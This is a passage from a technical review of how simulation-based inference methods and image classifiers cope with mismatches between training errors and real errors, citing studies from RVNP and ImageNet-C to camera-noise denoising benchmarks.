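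They also tried a variant on real COVID-19 data, using 284 two-week windows from four countries. It predicted the data better than a clean-trained network did, partly because its posterior was wider. They did not compare it with training on noisy data, which also widens the posterior. On a set of real decision experiments that the simulator already described well, the variant made almost no difference.

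### Learning the error from unlabelled observations

A laboratory or telescope may supply thousands of observations whose parameters are unknown. Together, these can show how real data differ from simulations. In the scalar example, simulated inputs have a variance of 2. If 10,000 real inputs have a variance of 3, an extra error of variance 1 would explain the difference. The standard error of that estimate is only 0.04. With ten real inputs, the standard error would be 1.3, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

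O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, built a method called RVNP on this idea:

1. One network learns the simulator's likelihood from clean simulations, and another learns the posterior.
2. A third component describes the real errors as normal, with mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix. In one version the covariance is the same everywhere (RVNP-G), and in the other it depends on the parameters (RVNP-L).
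3. The program adjusts the covariance and the posterior together to make the real observations as probable as possible.
4. It then draws errors with the learned covariance, adds them to simulated data and continues training the posterior network on these.

The last step is contaminated training. RVNP estimates the training error distribution $q$ from data instead of relying on the user's guess, although the user still chooses the distribution's general form.

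O'Callaghan and colleagues used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled observations per problem. The table shows the average log density of each method's posterior at the true parameters. Higher values are better, and a difference of 1 means a density 2.7 times as high. The two rows before the RVNP results show methods that also use the unlabelled data.

| Method | Epidemic, late reporting | Pendulum, noisier than assumed | Star spectra, unusual stars | Pendulum, ignored damping |
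|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | −6.0 | 0.5 | −8.2 | −719 |
| NNPE | 0.1 | −1.2 | −22.2 | −4.8 |
| Self-consistency | about −1,000 | −1.3 | −33.7 | −5,293 |
| Domain adaptation | −34.6 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −470 |
| RVNP-G | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | −15 |
| RVNP-L | 1.3 | 3.8 | 0.2 | −248 |

On the epidemic, NNPE achieved most of the improvement over clean training, and its intervals were slightly too wide. RVNP-L assigned the true parameters about three times as much density as NNPE did. This comparison was somewhat harder for NNPE than the original one because O'Callaghan and colleagues had mixed the six summary statistics with a linear transformation, which spreads an error in one statistic over several inputs. Spike-and-slab noise treats those errors as independent, while a full covariance matrix can represent their correlation. O'Callaghan and colleagues also used a slab four times as wide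 as Ward and colleagues had.

Fixed noise did badly on the pendulum with noisier measurements and on the star spectra. The real pendulum measurements had 20% noise, while the simulator used 5%. Training on clean data still gave accurate estimates, but with far too little uncertainty. NNPE's estimates were much less accurate, and its intervals were still too narrow. A broad noise distribution can therefore reduce accuracy without making the uncertainty estimates reliable.

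Both approaches also did worse than clean training when the epidemic simulator was correct. Clean training scored 3.2, compared with 2.0 for RVNP-L and 1.4 for both RVNP-G and NNPE. Learning the error did not eliminate this gap, because the fitted covariance rarely shrinks to zero.

RVNP depends on the assumed distribution of the parameters as well as on the form of the error. If the real parameters varied more than the prior allows, they would spread out the data just as extra noise does. An error model that is normal with mean zero cannot represent a systematic shift, such as the constant offset discussed earlier. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest adding an average shift or known physics to the error model where appropriate.

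Every method failed on the damped pendulum. Friction shrinks the real swings to 37% of their original size over ten seconds, but the simulator leaves friction out. The best undamped fit has roughly 63% of the true initial amplitude, so a swing that starts at 8 looks like one with a constant amplitude of about 5. That is within the normal range, so the unlabelled data need not look unusual. NNPE scored best because its posterior was much wider, but it still missed the true values most of the time.

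### Self-consistency and domain adaptation

Mishra and colleagues proposed the self-consistency method in 2025. It relies on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

$$p(x)=\frac{p(x\,|\,\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\,|\,x)}.$$

The left side does not depend on $\theta$, so the right side must have the same value for every $\theta$. For each unlabelled observation, the method evaluates the right side at several parameter values, using the network's posterior and a known or learned likelihood. A training penalty then reduces the variation among the results.

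Self-consistency pushes the network towards the exact posterior of the assumed simulator, even for data unlike any simulation. It addresses the extrapolation failure that Cannon and colleagues found, but not the error in the simulator. The epidemic results fit this account. Self-consistency had the highest score of all methods, 3.3, when the simulator was correct, and the lowest with late reporting. The learned likelihood may have contributed to the low score, since it also had to extrapolate.

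Elsemüller and colleagues (2025) evaluated a different approach, domain adaptation, for amortised inference. The network converts each input into learned summaries, and training adds a penalty on the distance between the summary distributions for simulated and real data. This favours summaries in which the two look alike. The usual distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar points are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. It is zero only if the distributions match.

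Matching the distributions can remove information as well as error. Suppose the simulated parameters centre on 0 and the real ones on 2. Summaries that make the two populations look the same must remove that difference, so the estimates for the real data move towards 0. The star spectra are close to this case, because the real stars contain far less metal than the simulated ones. Domain adaptation improved the average log density on the spectra from −8.2 to −1.1 but raised the typical parameter error by about two thirds. On the epidemic, its posteriors were even more overconfident than those from clean training.

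### Pairs with known parameters

RoPE (Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025) applies when a separate, more expensive measurement gives the true parameters for a few real observations. It adjusts the network's summaries so that each of these observations resembles simulations with the same parameters. It then uses optimal transport to match a batch of new observations to a batch of simulations at the lowest total distance. The posterior for each new observation is a weighted average of the posteriors for the simulations matched to it.

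In the comparison by Arunkumar and colleagues, a simplified version with 500 cases with known parameters closed 99.8% of the gap on the epidemic. Its squared error was 0.09, less than a tenth of NNPE's. These parameters help because the method can learn from them directly how each delay pattern changes the data.

The same version failed on SLCP, where it widened the gap by 5% in the median of ten runs. A fuller version did much worse, with a classifier score of about 0.90 against 0.76 for clean training (lower is better). These results are weak evidence against RoPE itself, because Arunkumar and colleagues wrote their own implementation and matched only 12 test observations at a time, whereas the published tests used hundreds. Increasing the number to 200 improved the score from 0.892 to 0.856.

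Known cases are also useful to someone who trains with noise. With 500 of them, a user could measure how wrong the estimates are at several noise strengths and choose the best strength, which would have prevented the −88% result on the Gaussian problem.

### Robust summaries and generalised Bayesian inference

Some methods try to ignore the faulty part of the data instead of modelling the error. In *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023) penalise summaries that differ between the observed and simulated data. In the example with an unknown mean and the wrong variance, this would favour keeping the sample mean and dropping the standard deviation. They report accurate results whether or not the simulator was correct, and they applied the method to radio measurements that their simulator could not fully reproduce.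 Training uses the observed data, so each new data set requires a new network. The method also loses information if the mismatched summary is the one that identifies the parameter.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* adjusts the summary of the observed data without retraining. The method chooses the summary value whose typical simulated data are closest to the observed data in MMD. Each observation has limited influence on this distance, so a minority of extreme outliers cannot move the result far. The method suits data sets of many independent observations, such as reaction times, better than a single epidemic curve.

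Generalised Bayesian inference changes the rule for updating the parameters. It replaces the log-likelihood with a loss that grows slowly for implausible data:

$$\pi_\ell(\theta\,|\,x)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\beta\,\ell(\theta,x)}.$$

The user has to choose the loss $\ell$ and the weight $\beta$, which determine how wide the resulting distribution is. This distribution is no longer the posterior under a stated error distribution, so its 90% intervals need a separate check. Until recently, most such methods also needed a new sampling run for each data set. The 2026 work on amortised and provably robust inference mentioned earlier removes that need and limits the effect of contamination.

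### Detecting that the simulator is wrong

A user could keep the clean-trained network for ordinary data and switch to a robust method only when something looks wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for detecting such cases. During training, an extra penalty makes the learned summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. The program then computes the MMD between the summaries of the real data and those of simulations. The test flags the real data if this distance is larger than in, for example, 95% of comparisons among simulations alone. In their experiments, the network's posterior agreed with that of a standard sampling method when the simulator was correct, and the two differed more as the simulator became more wrong.

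Such a test often has little power with a single observation. In the scalar example, an offset of 2 triggers a 5% test only about 29% of the time, because most shifted inputs are still within the usual range. A larger sample would reveal the shift, but a real population with unusual parameters would trigger the test too. The learned summaries may also leave out the faulty feature. If they keep only the sample mean, a test based on them cannot detect a wrong variance.

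The denoising method of Ward and colleagues gives more specific information by computing, for each summary statistic, the probability that its error came from the slab. The probability starts at 50% and rises if the statistic disagrees with the simulator. In the epidemic with late reporting, it rose only for the day-to-day correlation, which would lead a user to check the daily counts. In the Gaussian problem, where small errors affected every input, the probabilities hardly changed. Sometimes the method shows that two statistics cannot both be right but not which one is wrong.

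An alarm also does not measure how far off the estimates are. Doubling the variance in the Gaussian example is easy to detect, yet an exact analysis would still estimate the mean without bias. In the damped pendulum example, the estimated amplitude can have a large error even when the data look normal. Detecting such errors requires outside knowledge, such as a separate measurement of the amplitude or the fact that real pendulums slow down.

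## Controlled experiments: training on one image corruption and testing on another

Researchers can study mismatches between training and test errors more directly with image classifiers than with simulators, because they choose both kinds of error, every photograph has a known label, and a program can apply exactly the same corruption to thousands of images. They can train a network on one kind of corruption and test it on others to measure how far its robustness transfers.

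### Fifteen ways to damage a photograph

Many of these experiments use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It consists of copies of the validation photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, damaged by 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Three types are noise, four are blur, four are weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same types to much smaller images.

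The benchmark's usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, give the formula for a single corruption $c$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate at severity $s$, and the denominator is the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mCE averages this ratio over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, gets 60.8% of the damaged images wrong and AlexNet gets 78.9% wrong, so ResNet-50's mCE is about 77%. Some papers use "mCE" for the plain average error.

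### Two results that seem to conflict

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. They then trained a version of ResNet-50 from random starting weights on one type of distortion at a time. Each network beat human observers on its own distortion. But a network trained on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, was close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

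Adding more distortions to the training data hardly helped networks handle noise they hadn't trained on. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight image types at once, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on everything they had trained on, but reached only 11–14% accuracy on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise alone scored above 70%.

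Two years later, Rusak and colleagues reported the opposite. They further trained a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding ImageNet-C's three noise types, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

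The table shows their results for selected corruptions, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for AugMix, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues that trains on blends of transformed copies of each image and adds no noise.

| Test corruption | Clean training | Gaussian noise | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 41% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% | 38% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% | 35% |
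| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | 54% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% | 49% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 47% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 69% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 51% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 57% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 60% |

Training on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, one of the two types the earlier networks had failed on. Training on speckle noise, which is stronger in bright pixels, also raised accuracy, to 49% on impulse noise and 46.4% on ImageNet-C as a whole.

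Rusak and colleagues chose the noise strength by measuring accuracy on ImageNet-C. A user who does not know which corruptions the network will face cannot do this, so the figures may be too optimistic for noise chosen without that knowledge. The comparison network also had no further training on clean images, but the nearly unchanged clean accuracy suggests that this matters little.

Training on noise that matches the test noise does not give the best accuracy on other corruptions. When Rusak and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise whose strength was drawn at random from the five levels used in ImageNet-C, accuracy on that noise was 67%, compared with 58% when they trained at the single strength of 0.5. Accuracy on corruptions other than noise was lower with the ImageNet-C levels, at 45.2% compared with 47.1%.

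### Four possible explanations

The two studies differ in the strength of the training noise, the severity of the test, the share of clean images and the starting weights.

Rusak and colleagues note that the earlier study used much stronger noise. Half of its salt-and-pepper levels turned at least 50% of the pixels black or white. The study also reduced each image's contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made the noise 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture. But strong training noise doesn't always prevent transfer. The Gaussian noise that worked best, at 0.5, was stronger than the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, at 0.38.

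Strong noise in the test is a better explanation, because it can hide partial robustness. Rusak and colleagues measured how much uniform noise it takes to make a network misclassify a typical image. The median length of the noise vector was 39.1 after clean training and 74.9 after training with Gaussian noise. Spread over the 150,528 numbers in an image, these lengths correspond to standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.19. A test at 0.15 would show a clear benefit from noise training, but at 0.4 both networks might be close to guessing. In the earlier study, every network that had not trained on a given noise, including the one trained on clean images, was near chance on it, so the test could not distinguish a network that tolerates twice as much noise from one that has gained nothing.

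The share of clean images matters too. Wiemann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They trained a convolutional network from random weights on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Training alternated between clean and noisy epochs (passes through the training data), and they varied how many of the 100 epochs used Gaussian noise. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

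| Noisy epochs | Clean images | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7% | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 24.9% | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| 50 | 28.3% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 50.7% | 51.9% |

Training with noise in every epoch made the network worse on blur, weather and digital effects than clean training did, but using noise only in every second epoch made it better. Whether noise training appears to transfer to other corruptions can therefore depend on whether clean images are mixed in. However, a lack of clean images cannot fully explain the earlier failure. About one in eight training images for the networks trained on eight image types was an undistorted colour photograph, and those networks still failed on the noise left out of their training.

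The starting weights seem to matter less. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch, but they give no figures. Ford and colleagues had trained InceptionV3, another convolutional network, from scratch with Gaussian noise and gained 3.9 percentage points on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture with their own method and gained 7.9. But Ford and colleagues had also added noise of varying strength to every image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. The CIFAR-100 results show that the benefit of training on noise can transfer to other corruptions without pretraining.

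A fifth difference may have helped Gaussian noise transfer to impulse noise. After adding the noise, the program clips every value to the range from black to white. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 32% of mid-grey values end up fully black or white, as do more than half of the values that started at either extreme. Strong clipped Gaussian noise therefore looks partly like salt-and-pepper noise. Uniform noise on a low-contrast picture produces fewer black or white values unless the noise has a very wide range.

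The two studies are compatible if the severity of the test and the mix of training images account for most of the difference in their results. Neither study varied these factors together in a single experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Coarse and fine detail

In the ImageNet-C table, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on pixelation and JPEG compression by about 10 points, left accuracy on brightness and contrast unchanged, and slightly lowered accuracy on fog. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern by the scale of the detail that each corruption affects.

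A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies describe fine texture and sharp edges. Natural images vary mostly at low frequencies, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. Training with noise therefore makes the network depend less on fine detail and more on coarse structure, just as it reduced the influence of weakly varying inputs in the earlier linear example. Fog and contrast changes alter that coarse structure. The brightness result also fits the earlier argument that isotropic noise almost never shifts all pixels together.

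Yin and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10 by adding noise of a fixed overall magnitude, restricted to certain frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian noise did far better than one trained on clean images when the added noise was high-frequency. On noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the clean-trained network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one. Filtering out fine detail before images reached the network had similar effects, improving accuracy on noise and blur but lowering it on fog and contrast changes.

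Adversarial training, which uses small perturbations chosen to fool the network, can make this trade-off extreme. In a comparison by Rusak and colleagues, a larger network trained this way classified 4.6% of foggy images correctly, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary network of the same depth.

Matching a corruption's frequencies is not always enough to protect against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency "fog noise", which has the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% on the heaviest, even though the network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Fog and fog noise differ in shape. Fog lays a connected haze over the picture, while fog noise gives each wave an independent random strength and is as likely to darken an area as to brighten it. *Improving robustness against common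 corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the damage that such noise does to the statistics of natural images.

Handwritten digits are a counterexample. Rusak and colleagues trained a network with Gaussian noise and tested it on MNIST-C, a set of digits with 15 kinds of corruption. Average accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.4%, and about half of the gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. A likely reason is that pixel values are clipped to between 0 and 1. After clipping, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 can only brighten a black background and darken white strokes, each by 0.2 on average. Zero-mean noise therefore lowers contrast by about 40% and makes the background greyish, much like fog. Photographs contain fewer pure blacks and whites, so clipping changes their contrast less.

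### Similarity between training and test damage

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) propose a more general rule, that training on altered images helps if some of those images happen to resemble the test damage. Their first example is motion blur. They trained networks on several kinds of altered images, none of which included motion blur. Geometric changes helped a great deal, but colour changes didn't help at all. The program that altered the images overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaying shifted copies produces something close to a blur.

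To measure similarity, they use the last hidden layer of a network trained without the alterations under study. For an image change $t$, let $f(t)$ be the average shift that it causes in the units of that layer. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\| .$$

$A$ is a large sample (here 100,000) of the changes that training may apply, and the average is over random versions of the corruption. Only the closest change in $A$ counts, however rare it is.

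Mintun and colleagues combined nine basic image changes in all 512 possible ways, trained a network on each combination, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between error and the distance from training images to corrupted images was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but not for brightness. Adding solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, brought the training images closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, while adding sideways shifts brought them closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise.

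Test error can stay low even if only a small share of the training images have the same corruption as the test images. When networks were trained on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, their error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. If 1% of the training images have impulse noise, the earlier worst-case bound allows a loss on impulse noise 100 times as high as the training loss, but a network can do much better if it recognises the type of corruption.

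The account also explains why good benchmark scores can mislead. Researchers exclude the test corruptions from training, but other changes they make to the training images may look almost the same. Rusak and colleagues point out that AugMix includes posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels and makes an image look like a heavily compressed JPEG. When Mintun and colleagues built a test set of corruptions very different from those in ImageNet-C, methods designed for robustness did significantly worse than on the original benchmark. Some still did better than ordinary training, so part of their benefit extended beyond the original corruptions.

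Experiments with learned noise are consistent with this. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate noise that confuses the classifier as much as possible, drawn independently for each pixel, and trained the classifier against it. The median length of such noise needed to cause a misclassification was 32 after ordinary Gaussian training and 95 after this training. Yet accuracy on corruptions other than noise (blur, weather and digital effects) rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%. When the generator could also correlate neighbouring pixels, its noise began to look like snow, and accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%.

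Adding photographs repainted in the style of other pictures to training with Gaussian noise had a larger effect on the corruptions that noise had failed to help with. Accuracy rose from 44% to 57% on fog and from 39% to 53% on contrast. The more varied training set did not help with every corruption, however, and accuracy on zoom blur fell from 42% to 36%.

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) found similarly uneven transfer for the much stronger alterations that people use to get banned images past automatic filters. Training on 19 types of disguise gave high accuracy on those types but only limited gains on three others, and accuracy jumped when the researchers added a type related to one of the three. The same training slightly improved results on eight other ImageNet test sets. In the reverse direction, AugMix helped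 greatly with one of the unseen disguises and not at all with another, so the results do not show that robustness transfers only one way. Some larger networks trained on no disguises did better on the unseen ones than a 200-layer network trained on all 19.

Calculating the distance measure requires examples of the actual error. Users can apply it to explain a failure afterwards or to help choose training images for a known problem, but not to determine how close the training data are to an error that nobody has seen. The measure also depends on a network's internal features, which may separate two kinds of noise that look alike to people.

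### Occasional noisy epochs

Wiemann and colleagues published their alternating method in July 2026. They scale each noisy update to 0.4 times the typical size of a recent clean update to keep noisy epochs from disrupting what the network has learned. Their main CIFAR-100-C result for Gaussian noise, an error of 47.5%, matches the row for 10 noisy epochs in the earlier table.

They describe this result as coming from one noisy epoch in every five, which would be 20 out of 100. The error with 20 was slightly lower, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Without the scaling, the error on CIFAR-100-C fell further, to 43.1%, but the error on clean images rose to 27.6%.

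AugMix was much more effective on this benchmark. Trained without added noise, it reached 36.9%, or 34.6% with the noise types excluded from testing. Adding occasional Gaussian noise lowered these figures to 35.3% and 33.9%. AugMix exposes the network to a wider range of changes, which should help according to the similarity account. But it also uses an extra loss term that rewards consistent answers for different versions of an image, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

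On ImageNet, Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned networks that others had trained. The next table shows error rates for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of familiar objects instead of damaged photographs.

| Network and training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
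| ResNet-50, clean | 25.8% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 25.5% | 88.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, impulse noise | 25.1% | 87.3% | 61.8% |
| Transformer, clean | 20.1% | 69.5% | 55.9% |
| Transformer, Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 66.1% | 53.8% |
| Transformer, impulse noise | 20.0% | 67.7% | 54.7% |

The paper labels the ImageNet-C figures as mCE, but they are plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's. Even as an error rate, the 89.1% for ResNet-50 is puzzling, because Rusak and colleagues measured 60.8% on the same benchmark for a network with nearly the same accuracy on clean images. For the brightness corruption, the newer study reports an error of 79%, and Rusak and colleagues report 32%. The gap suggests that the newer study prepared or evaluated the images differently. Its comparisons between training methods may still be valid, but a gain of 1.8 points from such a weak starting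 point is little evidence of how much a normally performing ResNet-50 would gain.

The transformer results do not fit the frequency account well. Training with Gaussian noise lowered the error on all 15 corruptions, including fog (by 3.4 points) and contrast (by 2.5 points). The error fell more on fog than on any of the four types of blur. Occasional noise may have improved the network more generally, since the error on clean images fell too.

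### The best noise for different networks and tasks

In the ImageNet experiments, impulse noise worked better for ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise for the transformer. Wiemann and colleagues explain this by the mistakes each architecture tends to make. Convolutional networks build their answers from small neighbourhoods, and impulse noise makes individual pixels unreliable. They suggest that transformers rely too much on weak patterns that cover large areas, which Gaussian noise disturbs. In the examples shown, maps of the image regions that influence each network changed as expected.

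The CIFAR-100 results are an exception to this rule. That network was also convolutional, yet training with Gaussian noise gave a lower error on damaged images than training with impulse noise, 47.5% against 49.3%. The ImageNet comparison covers only one network of each kind, and the two also differed in other ways, including the fine-tuning algorithm. It supports trying several kinds of noise on a new network, but it is weak evidence for choosing the noise by architecture alone.

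The effect of training with noise also depends on the task. Yi, Yang and colleagues tested video classifiers in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021). The tests included faults that spread over several frames, such as lost data packets and changes in frame rate. Training with noise lowered accuracy on both clean and damaged videos, although similar training helps image classifiers. Ferianc and Bohdal compared many kinds of noise across tasks and data sets in *Navigating Noise* (2023). They found AugMix and mild image changes effective across computer vision tasks, but concluded that users need to adapt the noise to their field.

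### Noise with a learned structure inside the network

A June 2026 study tested the match between training and test errors by adding noise to a network's internal signals. Although this is not contaminated training, because the inputs stay clean, the experiment can separate the strength of noise from its structure. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, used a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing:

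1. They trained the network on clean pictures.
2. They passed clean and altered versions of the same pictures through it and recorded how the signals in its second layer changed.
3. They calculated the covariance of these changes, which describes how strongly each signal varies and which signals vary together.
4. They added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the second layer and retrained only the later layers, still on clean pictures.

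For comparison, they added independent noise of the same average strength. The table shows accuracy when the training noise came from the same kind of corruption as the test.

| Test alteration | No noise | Independent noise | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Black square over part of the picture | 46% | 44% | 78% |
| Contrast | 23% | 16% | 49% |
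| Impulse noise | 57% | 69% | 82% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

The average noise strength was the same in the last two columns, so the difference between them comes from the structure of the noise. This agrees with the weak-noise theory, in which correlated noise penalises sensitivity mainly in the directions where the noise is strong. Matched noise helped with every alteration except elastic distortion.

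Noise derived from one alteration gave little or no protection against the others, with a few exceptions. Noise derived from Gaussian-noise pictures also protected against impulse noise, and vice versa, whereas the 2018 results were near chance. Noise derived from brightened pictures likewise protected against snow, and vice versa, and both alterations lighten the picture. The similarity account would predict these pairs. Because the first layers stayed fixed, the network could not learn new low-level features, so training all the layers might allow more transfer.

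Stronger internal noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures, even when the noise had the right structure. The method also needs clean and altered versions of the same pictures to calculate the covariance. Anyone with such pairs already knows what the corruption looks like and could add it directly to the training images.

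## Tests against errors that arose naturally

In the image corruption experiments, programmers designed both the training errors and the test errors. Real errors come from camera sensors, hurried typists and noisy buses. Researchers have measured how well training on synthetic errors prepares a network for real ones in photography, translation, speech recognition and image classification. Synthetic errors gave almost no protection in some tests and worked nearly as well as real data in others. Much of the difference comes from how closely the synthetic errors imitate the process that produces the real ones.

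### Camera noise

Researchers traditionally tested denoising programs by adding independent Gaussian noise to clean photographs, because nobody knows what a real noisy photograph would look like without its noise. In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) instead photographed each scene twice from a tripod. They took one picture at a low sensitivity (ISO) setting with a long exposure, which leaves very little noise, and another at a high sensitivity with a short exposure, which gives the same brightness with much more noise. They then aligned the pictures, masked anything that had moved and corrected small changes in lighting. The resulting Darmstadt Noise Dataset covers 50 scenes and four cameras, including a smartphone.

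The table shows the quality of the denoised pictures as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error when brightness runs from 0 to 1. An extra 10 decibels (dB) means the mean squared error is a tenth as large.

| Method | Raw sensor data | Raw data, noise evened out | Processed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 39.39 | 39.39 | 29.98 |
| BM3D | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
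| MLP, trained on Gaussian noise | 42.70 | 45.70 | 34.14 |
| TNRD, trained on Gaussian noise | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |

BM3D is a hand-designed method from 2007 that filters groups of similar image patches together. TNRD, a trained network, had outperformed it in tests with synthetic noise. On real raw data, TNRD's typical squared error was about 46% larger than BM3D's. On processed pictures, TNRD did no better than leaving the noise in, while K-SVD, another older method, outperformed BM3D with 36.55 dB.

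Real camera noise differs from the usual synthetic noise in at least three ways. First, its strength depends on brightness. Light arrives as individual photons, and the variance of a random count grows with its mean, so Plötz and Roth model the noise variance at brightness $y$ as

$$\sigma^2(y)=\beta_1y+\beta_2 .$$

For one of their cameras at its lowest sensitivity, $\beta_1$ is about $2\times10^{-5}$ and $\beta_2$ is about $10^{-8}$, so the noise in a white area is about ten times as strong as in an area 1% as bright.

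Second, the camera's software makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. Each sensor pixel records only one colour, and the software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. If it fills a gap with the average of two neighbours, the error in the filled-in value has a correlation of 0.71 with the error in each neighbour. A network trained on independent noise may treat the resulting blotches as detail.

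Third, real noise was much weaker than researchers had assumed. Its standard deviation in the raw data averaged 2.74 on a scale of 255, while most published tests used at least 10. This makes the MLP result hard to interpret, because the available versions of that network had trained on noise of 10, 25 or 35. Plötz and Roth trained ten versions of TNRD for different noise strengths, so TNRD's failure is better evidence that the form of the noise matters.

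Their second test complicates this explanation. Before denoising, they applied a transformation that makes the noise roughly Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, but BM3D still beat TNRD by 1.45 dB. Transformed sensor data look unlike ordinary photographs, so TNRD may have had trouble with the image content as well as the noise.

Networks trained on synthetic noise did not always do worse than BM3D. *Chaining Identity Mapping Modules for Image Denoising* (2017) reports that a network trained only on synthetic noise came first on the Darmstadt photographs, with BM3D second.

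### Simulating the camera

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Convolutional Blind Denoising of Real Photographs*, kept the noise synthetic but imitated the steps by which a camera produces it:

1. The program takes a clean photograph and undoes the camera's brightness curve, which it picks at random from 201 measured curves. It keeps one colour per pixel, as a sensor would.
2. It adds Gaussian noise whose variance grows with brightness, with both noise parameters drawn at random from wide ranges.
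3. It fills in the missing colours and reapplies the brightness curve. To imitate compressed photographs, it also applies JPEG compression.

On the Darmstadt photographs, a network trained with simulated camera processing scored more than 5 dB higher than one trained on plain Gaussian noise, which means its squared error was more than two thirds lower. Guo and colleagues then alternated the synthetic pictures with 120 real noisy ones paired with nearly noise-free versions. This added another 0.3 to 0.5 dB, or 7–11% less squared error. Most of the improvement therefore came from the simulation, which drew on general knowledge of how cameras work.

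They also prepared for errors in their noise model. One part of their network estimates the noise strength at each pixel. The training loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, because underestimating the noise leaves visible grain, while overestimating it only loses some faint detail.

Later work relied more on measurement. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) proposed sampling noise directly from a real sensor instead of first fitting a formula to it. It also disputed earlier reports that noise models learned by neural networks outperform physical ones. Those comparisons had used inaccurate noise settings for the physical models.

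For the competition described in *NTIRE 2025 the 2nd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) in the Wild* (2025), the organisers measured the noise of a camera sensor and the blur of its lens, then applied both to clean images. The resulting inputs are realistic, but a program still generates the errors. *AIM 2025 Low-light RAW Video Denoising Challenge* (2025) instead provides real video from several devices under nine combinations of lighting and exposure, with nearly noise-free references.

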